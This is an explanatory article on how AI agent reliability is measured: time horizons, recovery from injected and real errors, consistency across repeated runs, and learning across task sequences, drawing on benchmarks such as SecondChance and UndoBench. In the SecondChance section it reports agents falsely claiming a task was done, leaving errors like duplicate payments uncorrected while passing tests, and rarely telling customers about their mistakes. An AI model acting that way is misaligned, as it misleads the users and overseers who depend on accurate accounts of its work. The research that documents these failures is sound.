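If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest, it completes 71% of one-hour tasks overall. If it had the same constant failure rate on all tasks, it would complete about 6% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually completes 25%, nearly all from the easier half. The average failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant on every task.

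Zhao proves that this ambiguity affects METR's curve whenever β is less than 1. The curve is then equally compatible with failure rates that stay constant, fall, or rise within each task, and more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct.

There is good evidence that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of them. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that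 take two. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### What a long horizon says about recovery

A long horizon is still some evidence that an agent can recover. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent is unlikely to do a week of such work without undoing anything. Kwa and colleagues also compared transcripts of failed runs and found that a later model adapted to its mistakes much better than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which more often repeated actions that had not worked.

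But the horizon cannot measure recovery separately from the error rate. Success falls to 50% after about 0.69 / (e(1 − r)) steps, so the horizon depends only on e(1 − r), the rate of uncorrected errors. An agent that errs once in 100 steps and corrects 90% of its errors reaches 50% at 693 steps, and so does an agent that errs once in 1,000 steps and corrects none. When a model's horizon doubles, it may have halved its error rate, or gone from correcting 80% of its errors to correcting 90%.

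Both quantities also depend on the type of work. Agents in Kwa and colleagues' study still struggled where they received no clear feedback. A programmer can spot an error from a failed test, but a badly chosen research direction gives no such signal, so an agent may notice fewer of its mistakes outside tasks with checkable answers. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam used internal company data to calculate 80% horizons on real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Weaker recovery could explain part of that gap, but so could harder tasks or missing context.

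The two agents with 693-step half-lives perform differently when conditions get worse. Suppose a tester adds one fault per 100 steps, such as a tool that returns the wrong file, and each agent corrects these faults at the same rate as its own errors. At 100 steps, the success rate drops from 90% to 82% for the agent that corrects 90% of its errors, and from 90% to 33% for the agent that corrects none.

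## Testing recovery from errors

A test that measures recovery separately from the error rate has to start from an error. Testers can inject a fault, such as a payment service that stops responding, or save a task just after an agent's own mistake and have agents continue from there. Reported rates of unaided recovery range from under 1% to more than half, mostly because testers chose different errors and counted different things as recovery.

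### Injecting a fault

An agent that fails after a fault may be bad at recovering, or it may never have been able to do the task. UndoBench, the October 2026 benchmark with the double-charged subscription, separates these explanations by running each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. Sah and colleagues then calculate the recovery rate only from pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

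recovery rate = (pairs in which both runs succeed) / (pairs in which the fault-free run succeeds)

The main experiment used 12 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription, wiring money and changing the structure of a database. In each faulty run, the server did what the agent asked, but its confirmation got lost. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 fault-free runs, or 83.5%. With the fault added, they recovered in 1,124 of those 2,406 cases, or 46.7%.

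Much of this rate depends on software outside the model. In a third of the trials, the harness repeated any failed call up to three times. This duplicated an effect, such as a charge, in 53% of those trials, and recovery was 42.8% in the cases that the models could otherwise solve. In another third, the harness attached an idempotency key to each request, a label that lets a server recognize and ignore a repeat. Recovery was 53.5% with these keys, although only three of the 12 workflows had servers that checked them. For subscription renewals, one of the three, recovery rose from 40% to 100%. With so few workflows, the overall difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

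Sah and colleagues later tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which succeeded in 79.2% of fault-free runs. They recovered in 21.5% of cases with simple retries and 33.2% with keys. When the researchers made every server check the keys, recovery rose to 97.2%. The models were the same, so the low rates were mostly due to the servers.

The timing of the fault mattered just as much. With simple retries, the two commercial models recovered in 78.4% of cases when the connection failed before the server had done anything, because repeating the request was harmless. Simple retries never worked on four workflows where a fault could occur halfway through a change, but checking the server's state before retrying raised recovery to 26%. A single recovery rate for injected faults is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports when the faults occurred and what protection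 the servers had.

### Scoring the repair step by step

UndoBench scores an agent by the effects it leaves behind. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, September 2026) also scores how well agents find an error and change their plans. Its tasks need several tool calls, some of which can run at the same time. An agent planning a trip, for example, can look up flights and hotels together once it knows the dates. The agent writes its plan as a graph that shows which calls depend on the results of others. After each round it sees the results, explains what went wrong and updates the graph.

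The 10,626 cases contain 14 types of error, including missing arguments, wrong dependencies and redundant calls. Some errors come from real runs, and the researchers inserted others into correct runs. In the easier cases, the error happened in the latest round, while in the harder ones an earlier error has spread or there are several errors at once.

Each response gets 15 scores, five each for the structure of the graph, the diagnosis and the new plan. A language model assigns most of them on a scale of 0, 0.5 or 1, and its scores exactly matched human scores 81% of the time. One score instead comes from carrying out the new plan. It is zero if the task fails. If the task succeeds, it is the minimum number of rounds needed divided by the number the agent took, so an agent that finishes a three-round task in four rounds scores 0.75.

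Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models tested, averaging 69.2 out of 100 on the easier cases and 66.9 on the harder ones. On the easier cases, it scored 78.9 for diagnosis but only 55.2 for its new plans. Even models with low scores still completed most tasks. GPT-4o mini averaged 42.0 on the easier cases but completed 89.3% of them, compared with 94.8% for Opus.

Whether a low score matters depends on the consequences of a wasted step. ParaRecover simulates its tools, so an unnecessary call only takes time, while an unnecessary payment request in UndoBench can charge a customer twice. Some evidence suggests that the scores measure something useful. When Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer higher-scoring responses, its completion rate on the easier cases rose from 91.8% to 94.3%, a result that does not depend on the judge.

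The researchers broke down two models' results by type of error, and both models were worst at diagnosing redundant calls. In the easier cases, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 69.3 for diagnosing redundant calls and 84.3 for diagnosing wrong parameters. A wrong parameter often produces an error message, but a redundant call returns a normal result.

### What injection misses

An agent's own errors often produce no error message. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line. The request is valid, so the system carries it out and returns a success message instead of a failure such as a timeout. Injecting errors into a test also leaves out the mistaken belief behind an error. An agent that has confused two phone lines may still confuse them when it checks its work.

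*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 619 failed runs by desktop agents to the error that caused each failure. Slips such as misclicks accounted for only 19%. The rest came from misreading the screen, planning badly, or stopping at the wrong time, and these errors typically spread for 17 steps before they surfaced. The sample overstates how common unnoticed errors are, because it excludes runs in which the agent noticed its mistake, fixed it, and finished the task.

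Injection still has practical advantages. The tester knows what broke and can repeat the same fault for any agent, without waiting for the agent to make a suitable mistake. Injection is also the natural way to test recovery from lost connections and crashed services, which an agent will meet in real work.

### Resuming from real errors

*Recovery-Bench* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the second design, had agents take over computers and action histories left by failed runs. GPT-5 underperformed on terminal tasks from a clean start but improved significantly in these takeovers. A score for the whole takeover does not show whether an agent failed to notice, find or repair the error.

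SecondChance, published in November 2026, separates these stages. Dokme and colleagues first collected 4,568 attempts by ten open-weight models at tasks from three existing benchmarks. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, supplied telephone and banking tasks with a simulated customer. BFCL gives the agent a scripted series of requests, and AppWorld has it work across a person's apps. The researchers did not insert any errors.

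A program then replayed every attempt, including successful ones, and flagged 1,886 candidate errors, which were changes to stored data that departed from the reference solution. The researchers selected from these using a fixed procedure that balanced error types and model sizes, without looking at how any agent performed afterward. Because a departure from the reference can be a legitimate alternative, an AI system screened the selection for doubtful cases, which were then reviewed individually. This left 129 errors.

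For each error, the researchers saved a checkpoint containing the state of the environment just after the mistake and the history the agent could see. Different agents can resume from the same point, although this usually means recovering from a mistake another model made.

Before testing any agent, the researchers also tried to establish whether each error could be fixed. They found and carried out a fix for 57 errors. For another 15, the environment's code showed that no available action could restore the correct state, and the remaining 57 were unresolved. The standard for a fix can be strict. In one BFCL task, a user asked to add a stock to a watchlist, but the agent bought a share and reported that it had added the stock. The agent could cancel the order but not delete it from the order book, so once it had placed the order it could not restore the correct state, even though a real customer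 might well have accepted the cancellation.

Each agent resumed from each checkpoint with four levels of help: no help, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of that action, and a repair plan. For the roaming error, the location would be the exact tool call and its place in the conversation. The repair plan adds what the call changed, a tested way to undo it if one exists, and when to involve the customer.

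Dokme and colleagues scored separately whether the agent had corrected the error by the end of the run and whether it had succeeded at the task, meaning it passed the original benchmark's test. They also checked whether the agent had damaged other data. A complete recovery requires correction, task success and no damage to other data. In tasks with a customer, the agent must also achieve what the customer asked for, follow company policy, tell the customer about the error and make no false claims.

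Twelve models produced 5,760 continuations. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did best, with the results below.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: fully recovered | All models: corrected | All models: fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice of an error | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the error | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

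The figures for GPT-6.1-sol come from 75 checkpoints, because only the open-weight models ran the AppWorld tasks. The next-best model, Gemma-4-31B, fully recovered in 3% of its runs without help and 12% with a plan.

These rates include many errors with no known fix. On the 37 fixable errors in τ²-bench and BFCL, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 81% when given a plan and fully recovered from 54%. With the other three levels of help, it fully recovered from 32% on average. Half of the 12 models stayed below 10% even with a plan. On AppWorld's 20 fixable errors, the best open-weight model reached 30%. For 12 of the 57 fixable errors, no model succeeded at any level of help, even in repeat runs. Agents may not have had enough information to find every fix that the researchers could carry out.

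The reasoning settings probably lowered the scores, since GPT-6.1-sol ran with low reasoning effort and several other models ran with reasoning switched off. Many of the open-weight models were also bad at the tasks. Only 28 of their 298 original attempts at the τ²-bench tasks had succeeded, so they would often have failed to finish even after a correction. Unlike UndoBench's paired runs, SecondChance's main recovery rates do not control for task ability.

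### Why a notice helps so little

Telling an agent that it had made a mistake helped little on average and for most of the models, but the effect on GPT-6.1-sol depended on the type of task. Dokme and colleagues gave it three attempts at each of the 18 fixable τ²-bench errors. It fully recovered in 20 of 54 attempts without help, 27 with a notice, 32 with the location and 44 with a plan. On BFCL, it fully recovered in 9 of 57 attempts without help, 6 with a notice, 3 with the location and 21 with a plan, so only the plan helped.

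Dokme and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues (2024) with finding that models often fail to correct their reasoning when asked to reconsider it without reliable feedback. Later studies of agents found that some can undo errors once they know what to restore. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took successful desktop runs, pushed the agent off course partway through, and tested whether it could return to the earlier state. They counted the state as restored if the screen matched and replaying the rest of the original actions still completed the task.

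Agents rarely returned to the earlier screen when left to continue by themselves, and the specialized desktop model EvoCUA-32B succeeded less than 1% of the time. When the researchers told agents to go back and showed them the screen to restore, success rose by an average of 17.9 percentage points. This suggests that agents have some ability to undo errors but rarely use it unprompted. The test probably misses other kinds of repair, because if an agent fixed a mistake another way and carried on, its screen would not match the earlier one.

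Adding a recovery step had little effect on success rates for full tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate went from 70.3% to 71.8%, a change within the variation between runs. EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, possibly because a failed attempt to go back can leave the agent in a worse state than the original error did.

### Correction without recovery, and success without correction

With a repair plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 τ²-bench errors but did not fully recover from any, because in all ten runs it still failed to do what the customer had originally asked.

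Models also sometimes passed a task without fixing the error. In AppWorld, the ten open-weight models passed the benchmark's own test in 84 runs across the four levels of help, but the original error remained at the end of 40 of these runs. Some of the 40 left a duplicate payment in place. The test evidently did not check for that damage, so a tester who looked only at task success would have counted all 84 runs as recoveries.

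With a plan, agents corrected the BFCL error at some point in 84 runs but undid the correction in 13 of them. Dokme and colleagues also ran a control on 18 BFCL errors in which the harness fixed the error before the agent resumed. Task success was 44 percentage points higher than in runs without help, so agents could often finish the task once the error was fixed. They still undid the repair at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

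### Telling the user

An agent that silently repairs a mistake may leave the user with wrong information, such as a confirmation for a ticket that no longer exists. SecondChance therefore requires the agent to disclose the mistake whenever there is a customer. On the fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the mistake in 74% of its runs without a repair plan. No other model did so in more than 6%, even when the harness had pointed out the error.

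A model's disclosure of an error is little evidence that it will correct the error. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of its runs but corrected none of the errors.

The benchmark lets an agent fix the error first and tell the customer afterwards. Dokme and colleagues recalculated the results under a stricter rule that requires the agent to explain the error and get the customer's agreement before repairing it. In the repeated runs on τ²-bench, GPT-6.1-sol's full recoveries fell from 32 to two when it was given the location of the error. When it was given a plan, they fell only from 44 to 43, because the plan had told it to ask first. Asking took more work. In the main study, full recoveries took a median of 15 model calls with a plan and 11 without one.

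Neither rule suits every case. Most customers would probably be happy for an agent to switch off roaming they never requested and tell them afterwards. But if the repair costs money or rules out another option, the customer has a stronger claim to decide.

### Why another study found far more recovery

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, October 2026) found that agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. The rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Its dataset, ReInBench, consists of 1,259 recorded runs by agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation.

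In one run, an agent searching for a flight clicks on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA". It notices the problem in the next step, and later reopens the airline's site and continues the search. This counts as a recovery even if the agent never books the right flight. An agent that keeps switching between two product pages and eventually picks the right one also counts as recovering, although nothing shows that it recognized the loop as a mistake. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the researchers could not identify a point at which the agent noticed its error.

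This definition is looser than SecondChance's definition of full recovery, but that explains only part of the gap. SecondChance's measure of correction is closer to what Duan and colleagues measured, and the correction rate without help was still only 21% for GPT-6.1-sol and 2% overall.

The choice of errors probably matters more. ReInBench includes any mistake the annotators found, such as a wrong click that the next screenshot reveals. Recoveries took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. SecondChance includes only errors that left wrong data behind, and more than half of those had no known fix. The models also differed, and the agents in ReInBench continued their own work instead of taking over from another model.

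Even a small model can have a high recovery rate when recovery is defined loosely, as a third study shows. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested software that monitors an agent and gives it advice when it gets stuck. The study took 200 points where the monitor had detected a failure and continued each run twice, once with advice and once without. The agent counted as recovered if it stopped repeating the failure and resumed making progress within ten steps. It recovered 33.5% of the time without advice and 60.5% with it. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, which is much smaller than several models that almost never recovered in SecondChance.

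The benefit to the finished task was less clear. The run with advice got a better final score in 74 of the 200 pairs, the same score in 101 and a worse one in 25. In ReInBench, recovery from individual errors also only weakly predicts completion. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. This fits the accumulation formula's assumption that one uncorrected error ruins the result, though easier tasks may also produce both more recoveries and more completions.

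### Errors that are no longer on the screen

On desktop tasks, ReInBench's rate of 54.8% is far above the rates Hu and colleagues found. Their benchmark, first called CUA-Recovery and now OS-RecoveryEval, starts from the 619 failed runs. For each run, the researchers identified the earliest decisive mistake the agent had not undone. They replayed the run to that point, or to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps later, and had the same model take over. This produced 2,250 starting states.

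Without help, GPT 5.5 completed the task from 21.7% of its states, Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%, and Kimi-K3 from 12.0%. Three weaker open-weight models stayed below 5%. These rates do not contradict ReInBench's, because each model here was retrying only errors that it had already failed to fix.

Recovery depended heavily on the type of error. When models took over immediately after the mistake, slips such as misclicks accounted for 33 of the 48 unaided recoveries, although they caused only about a fifth of the failures. No model recovered from a planning error without a hint. A misclick is usually visible on the next screen, while a bad plan can produce screens that all look normal.

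In the desktop study, telling the models that something had gone wrong raised recovery by about six percentage points for both GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A hint that identified the faulty step raised it by 20.3 points for GPT 5.5 and 17.3 points for Opus. In SecondChance, giving the location of the error made little difference on average. The results may differ because the desktop hint also named the application and the type of error, which brings it closer to a repair plan. The SecondChance average also comes mostly from weaker models, and the three weaker models in the desktop study gained less than five points from the hint.

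The harness showed each model only the 20 most recent screenshots. When models took over a task 25 steps after the error, the screenshot of the mistake was gone, and no model recovered. Hu and colleagues see the missing screenshot as a main cause, but there is little evidence from strong models. The published rates for Claude Opus 4.8 correspond to two recoveries from 11 states at 20 steps and none from seven at 25. The extra steps also gave the damage more time to spread.

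Finding an error did not guarantee that an agent could repair it. When the error was in a different application from the one on screen, agents without help returned to the right application in 33% of runs. With the detailed hint, they returned to it in 93% of runs but completed the task in only 9%. Most of the benchmark's states came from the three weaker models, which seldom completed these tasks even from a clean start.

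Training can improve recovery, at least in a weak model. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples of successful repairs, after removing any hints that had helped produce them. The model's unaided recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.3%, and its success rate from a clean start rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on a similar amount of error-free work raised clean-start success to 13.8% but left recovery at 0.35%.

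## Testing consistency by repeating the same task

An agent that recovers from an error in one run may not recover in the next. To measure this variation, testers run the same task several times, resetting the environment and the agent's memory before each run.

### At least one success, or all of them

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits work in which someone can easily check the results and discard the failures. Yao and colleagues give the example of writing code, where automatic tests can pick out a working program. They introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where a failed attempt may leave a real customer with the wrong booking.

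Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same ten tasks many times. A always solves the same six and never solves the other four, while B has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Both have a single-task accuracy of 60%, but they differ when tasks are repeated. For A, the chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts (pass^8) and the chance of succeeding at least once (pass@8) are both still 60%, averaged over the tasks. For B, pass^8 is 0.6^8, or 1.7%, and pass@8 is 1 − 0.4^8, or 99.9%. An airline would be better off with A because its failures are predictable, while a programmer with good tests would prefer B because it almost always produces a working program within eight attempts.

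Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth in average accuracy, at 58.3%, but second in pass^20, at 46.9%. If its chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, so it was much more like A than B.

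### Estimating both from a limited number of runs

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the standard estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The first estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The second is the share that contain at least one. The tester then averages over tasks.

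These estimates are right on average, but for a single task they can be far off when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. One of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with seven it would have been zero.

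A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, raises the observed success rate to the power k. It varies less than the standard estimate but tends to be too high. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses it for pass^20, so a task that an agent solved 19 times out of 20 contributes 36%. The standard estimate would count only tasks solved all 20 times.

### Measuring outcomes, paths and resources

Pass^k rewards an agent for succeeding as well as for being consistent. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately, and defined outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

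(2p − 1)^2

where p is the agent's success rate on the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A therefore scores 1. Agent B scores (1.2 − 1)^2, or 0.04.

An agent that fails every task also scores 1. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a similar case, in which the 2024 model had an outcome consistency of 0.76 but an accuracy of 20.5%. The score can help someone judge whether failures are predictable, but it doesn't measure how well the agent performs.

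Two more measures compare the paths that an agent takes in different runs. The first compares the proportions of each type of action, such as 60% searches and 40% page reads, between every pair of runs. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The second compares the order of the actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into the other's, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs. If an agent searches, reads and books in one run, then reads, searches and books in the next, it scores 1 for its mix of actions but 0.33 for their order.

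Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of resources such as time, money and calls to other software varies across runs. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios, and the score is exp(−average). An average ratio of 20% gives a score of 0.82, and 100% gives 0.37. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would make its costs very hard to budget for.

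### How consistent 15 models were

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks in the cleaned τ-bench set and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero for every model except the reasoning models, which lacked this option and ran with their defaults. Some variation remains even at zero, because rounding errors in the hardware's calculations depend on how busy the servers are.

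Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports outcome consistency ranging from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over both benchmarks. The preprint's scores were lower because its formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome.

The table shows three recent models. The Gemini scores come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and the GPT-5.5 scores come from Princeton's GAIA leaderboard and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

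| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome | Mix of actions | Order of actions | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
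| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

An outcome score of 0.84 means 75% to 83% of tasks ended the same way all five times. GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 on GAIA means only 38% to 58% did. The same model scored 0.83 on τ-bench, so consistency depends heavily on the type of task. GAIA agents search the live web, so some of the variation may come from the pages they find.

Agents generally chose similar actions from run to run but varied more in the order in which they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The outcome consistency formula also favors weak models, because it gives full credit for tasks they always fail. On GAIA, the least accurate agent got 12.9% right and tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. At that accuracy, its score could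 not have fallen below 0.55, however its successes were spread across the tasks.

Using only five runs makes every agent look more consistent than it is. Agent B's true score is 0.04, but its score over five runs would average about 0.23, because chance often produces lopsided results such as four successes and one failure. Even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2. The researchers chose to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate the underlying success rates. If the runs are independent, correcting for this effect would change the range from 0.55–0.87 to about 0.44–0.84.

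### Changing the wording or layout

Repeating an identical request doesn't test how an agent handles different wordings, though two customers rarely phrase a request the same way. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They divided accuracy on these versions by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1.

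Scores on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 on GAIA and 1.00 on τ-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.84 on τ-bench means its accuracy fell from 82% to about 69%. Most leading models handled new wording well on τ-bench, but several did much worse with it on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's tools give an agent few ways to act on a misreading, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different search.

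Some of the new versions changed more than the wording. In one original question, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names both France and Paris, so the agent has less to work out. The cap at 1 also distorts the scores, because random variation can lower a score but cannot raise it above 1.

The layout tests changed the format of the data but kept its meaning. In τ-bench, for example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. Most models lost little accuracy, with scores between 0.91 and 1.00 on GAIA. GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 on τ-bench, so the new layouts affected it more than the new wording did. The researchers used only moderate changes in their main tests, but they also describe a harsher version that shortens names to forms such as "flt_no" and replaces "basic economy" with "Y".

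Most models also did well when tools failed at random. But the harness retried failed calls up to three times, so based on the published probabilities, the agent would have seen only about 2% of calls fail.

### When variation is useful

Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. An agent that can solve a problem in several ways may also cope better when one is blocked, and training it to always use the same method could discourage it from finding better ones.

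Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that users can give each measure a different weight, leave it out, or treat it as a description instead of a target. A company that has to audit its agent's actions might want the same steps every time, while a research team might look only at the result.

This is a reasonable answer for paths, but the default consistency score still gives them a third of the weight, so an agent that finds several good paths loses points unless the user changes the formula. Variation in outcomes can be useful too. A programmer who can test every result has good reason to prefer agent B, even though A has the perfect outcome score. The measure suits work where each attempt counts and nobody checks it first.

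### How many runs it takes, and what they cost

A perfect record in a few runs is weak evidence of reliability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when every run of a task succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true success rate may be below 100%. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level. With 20 successes in 20 runs, the lower limit rises to 86%. Ruling out a rate below 99% would take 299 successes in a row.

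Averaging over many tasks reduces the number of runs needed for each one. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and the agent's true success rate is 80% on all of them. With ten runs per task, the standard error of the estimated pass^8 is about four percentage points. With 20 runs it falls to 2.5 points, for a margin of about five points either way. That is precise enough to compare agents whose scores differ widely, but it takes 1,000 runs per agent. More runs can't make up for having too few tasks, or tasks unlike the work the agent will do.

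Five runs per task are enough to show large differences in outcome consistency across a benchmark, if testers allow for the upward bias. They are too few to establish that an agent is dependable on any particular task, or to calculate the standard estimate of pass^8, which needs at least eight runs.

The cost grows in proportion to the number of runs. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* lists $18.82 for one pass through the tasks with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older, inexpensive model. At that price, five passes would cost about $94 and 20 would cost about $376, not including any tests of wording or layout. Rabanser and colleagues ran whole benchmarks 500 times in total for an earlier version of their study, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*.

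Companies may also have to pay for such tests more than once. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend reporting whether all k attempts succeed, and argue that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a change to the model, the prompt or a tool. A company that updates its agent every month would then have to repeat the affected tests after each update.

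## Testing practice and transfer across a sequence of tasks

To measure the effect of practice, a tester lets the agent keep its memory through a sequence of related tasks and checks whether the earlier tasks helped with the later ones. Most current tests leave the model's weights unchanged, so whatever the agent learns has to be in its input, notes or files.

### Why rising scores do not prove learning

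A rising score is weak evidence of learning because the later tasks may be easier. If an office gives its AI travel agent trips with several stops in week one and direct flights in week five, the agent's success rate will rise even if it remembers nothing. If the tasks get harder instead, the score can stay flat even though the agent is learning.

The set of tasks being scored can also change during a sequence. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass one level before it can attempt the next. In a run that allowed a second try at failed levels, the median pass rate of 17 agents on the levels they reached rose from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. But each rate covers only the tasks where the agent passed every earlier level, so the later rates are based on fewer and more favorable tasks.

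Subtracting the score of a stateless run on the same tasks solves both problems. Whatever makes a task easy or hard for the system affects both runs equally, so any gain comes from experience or chance. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent built on Mistral Large attempted the same 97 tasks four times. Without memory, its pass rate averaged 6.4% and stayed flat across rounds. Keeping its experience added 3.9 percentage points, and instruction added 10.6.

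Repeating identical tasks keeps their difficulty constant, but an agent may improve just by remembering the answers. A sequence of different tasks that share something the agent can learn is a better test of practice.

### Gain as a share of the room for improvement

A system that already scores close to the maximum can't gain much. Asawa and colleagues, who built Continual Learning Bench, therefore divide the gain by the room the system had left:

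normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If the maximum is 1, a system that goes from 0.60 to 0.70 gains 25% of its headroom. One that goes from 0.20 to 0.50 gains 37.5%, but still scores lower than the first system did without any experience. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report normalized reward, which measures every system against GPT-5.4's stateless score. A buyer who wants the best results should look at reward, while gain better measures how much a system learned.

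Richard Hake used this normalized gain formula in a 1998 survey of about 6,000 physics students. It magnifies changes near the maximum score. A system that drops from 0.95 to 0.90 has a normalized gain of −100%, while one that drops from 0.20 to 0.15 has a normalized gain of about −6%.

### One sequence, from first query to migration

The product database in Continual Learning Bench has ten tables and covers 150,000 products across office supplies, electronics and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each of the 40 questions. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0.

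Question 8 asks how many verified purchases there are in the electronics data. An agent that remembers that electronics reviews are in the table "g2_reviews" and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent that has to rediscover these facts needs three queries and scores 0.80.

After question 20, a migration makes some of this knowledge outdated, and an agent has to notice this to do well on the second half. The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so an agent that relies on its old notes gets an outdated price and no error message. For musical instruments, the designers split the review dates into separate year and month columns and erased 30% of the original dates.

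Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best on this sequence when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 0.55 per question with its history and 0.21 without, a normalized gain of 43.6%. The same model with no memory software averaged 0.38 when its whole history was included in its input, up from 0.16 without the history. Much of that second gain came from reducing the number of questions that scored zero, which happened often without the history and rarely with it.

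### Which tasks qualify

Asawa and colleagues included a sequence only if it left every system plenty of room for improvement, its problems shared some hidden structure, and earlier problems produced observations or feedback that revealed this structure. Two or three experts in each field then checked that the work was realistic and that someone who could remember earlier problems would measurably improve at it.

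The six sequences contain 301 problems.

| Work | Problems | What an agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a database | 40 | Naming and format conventions |
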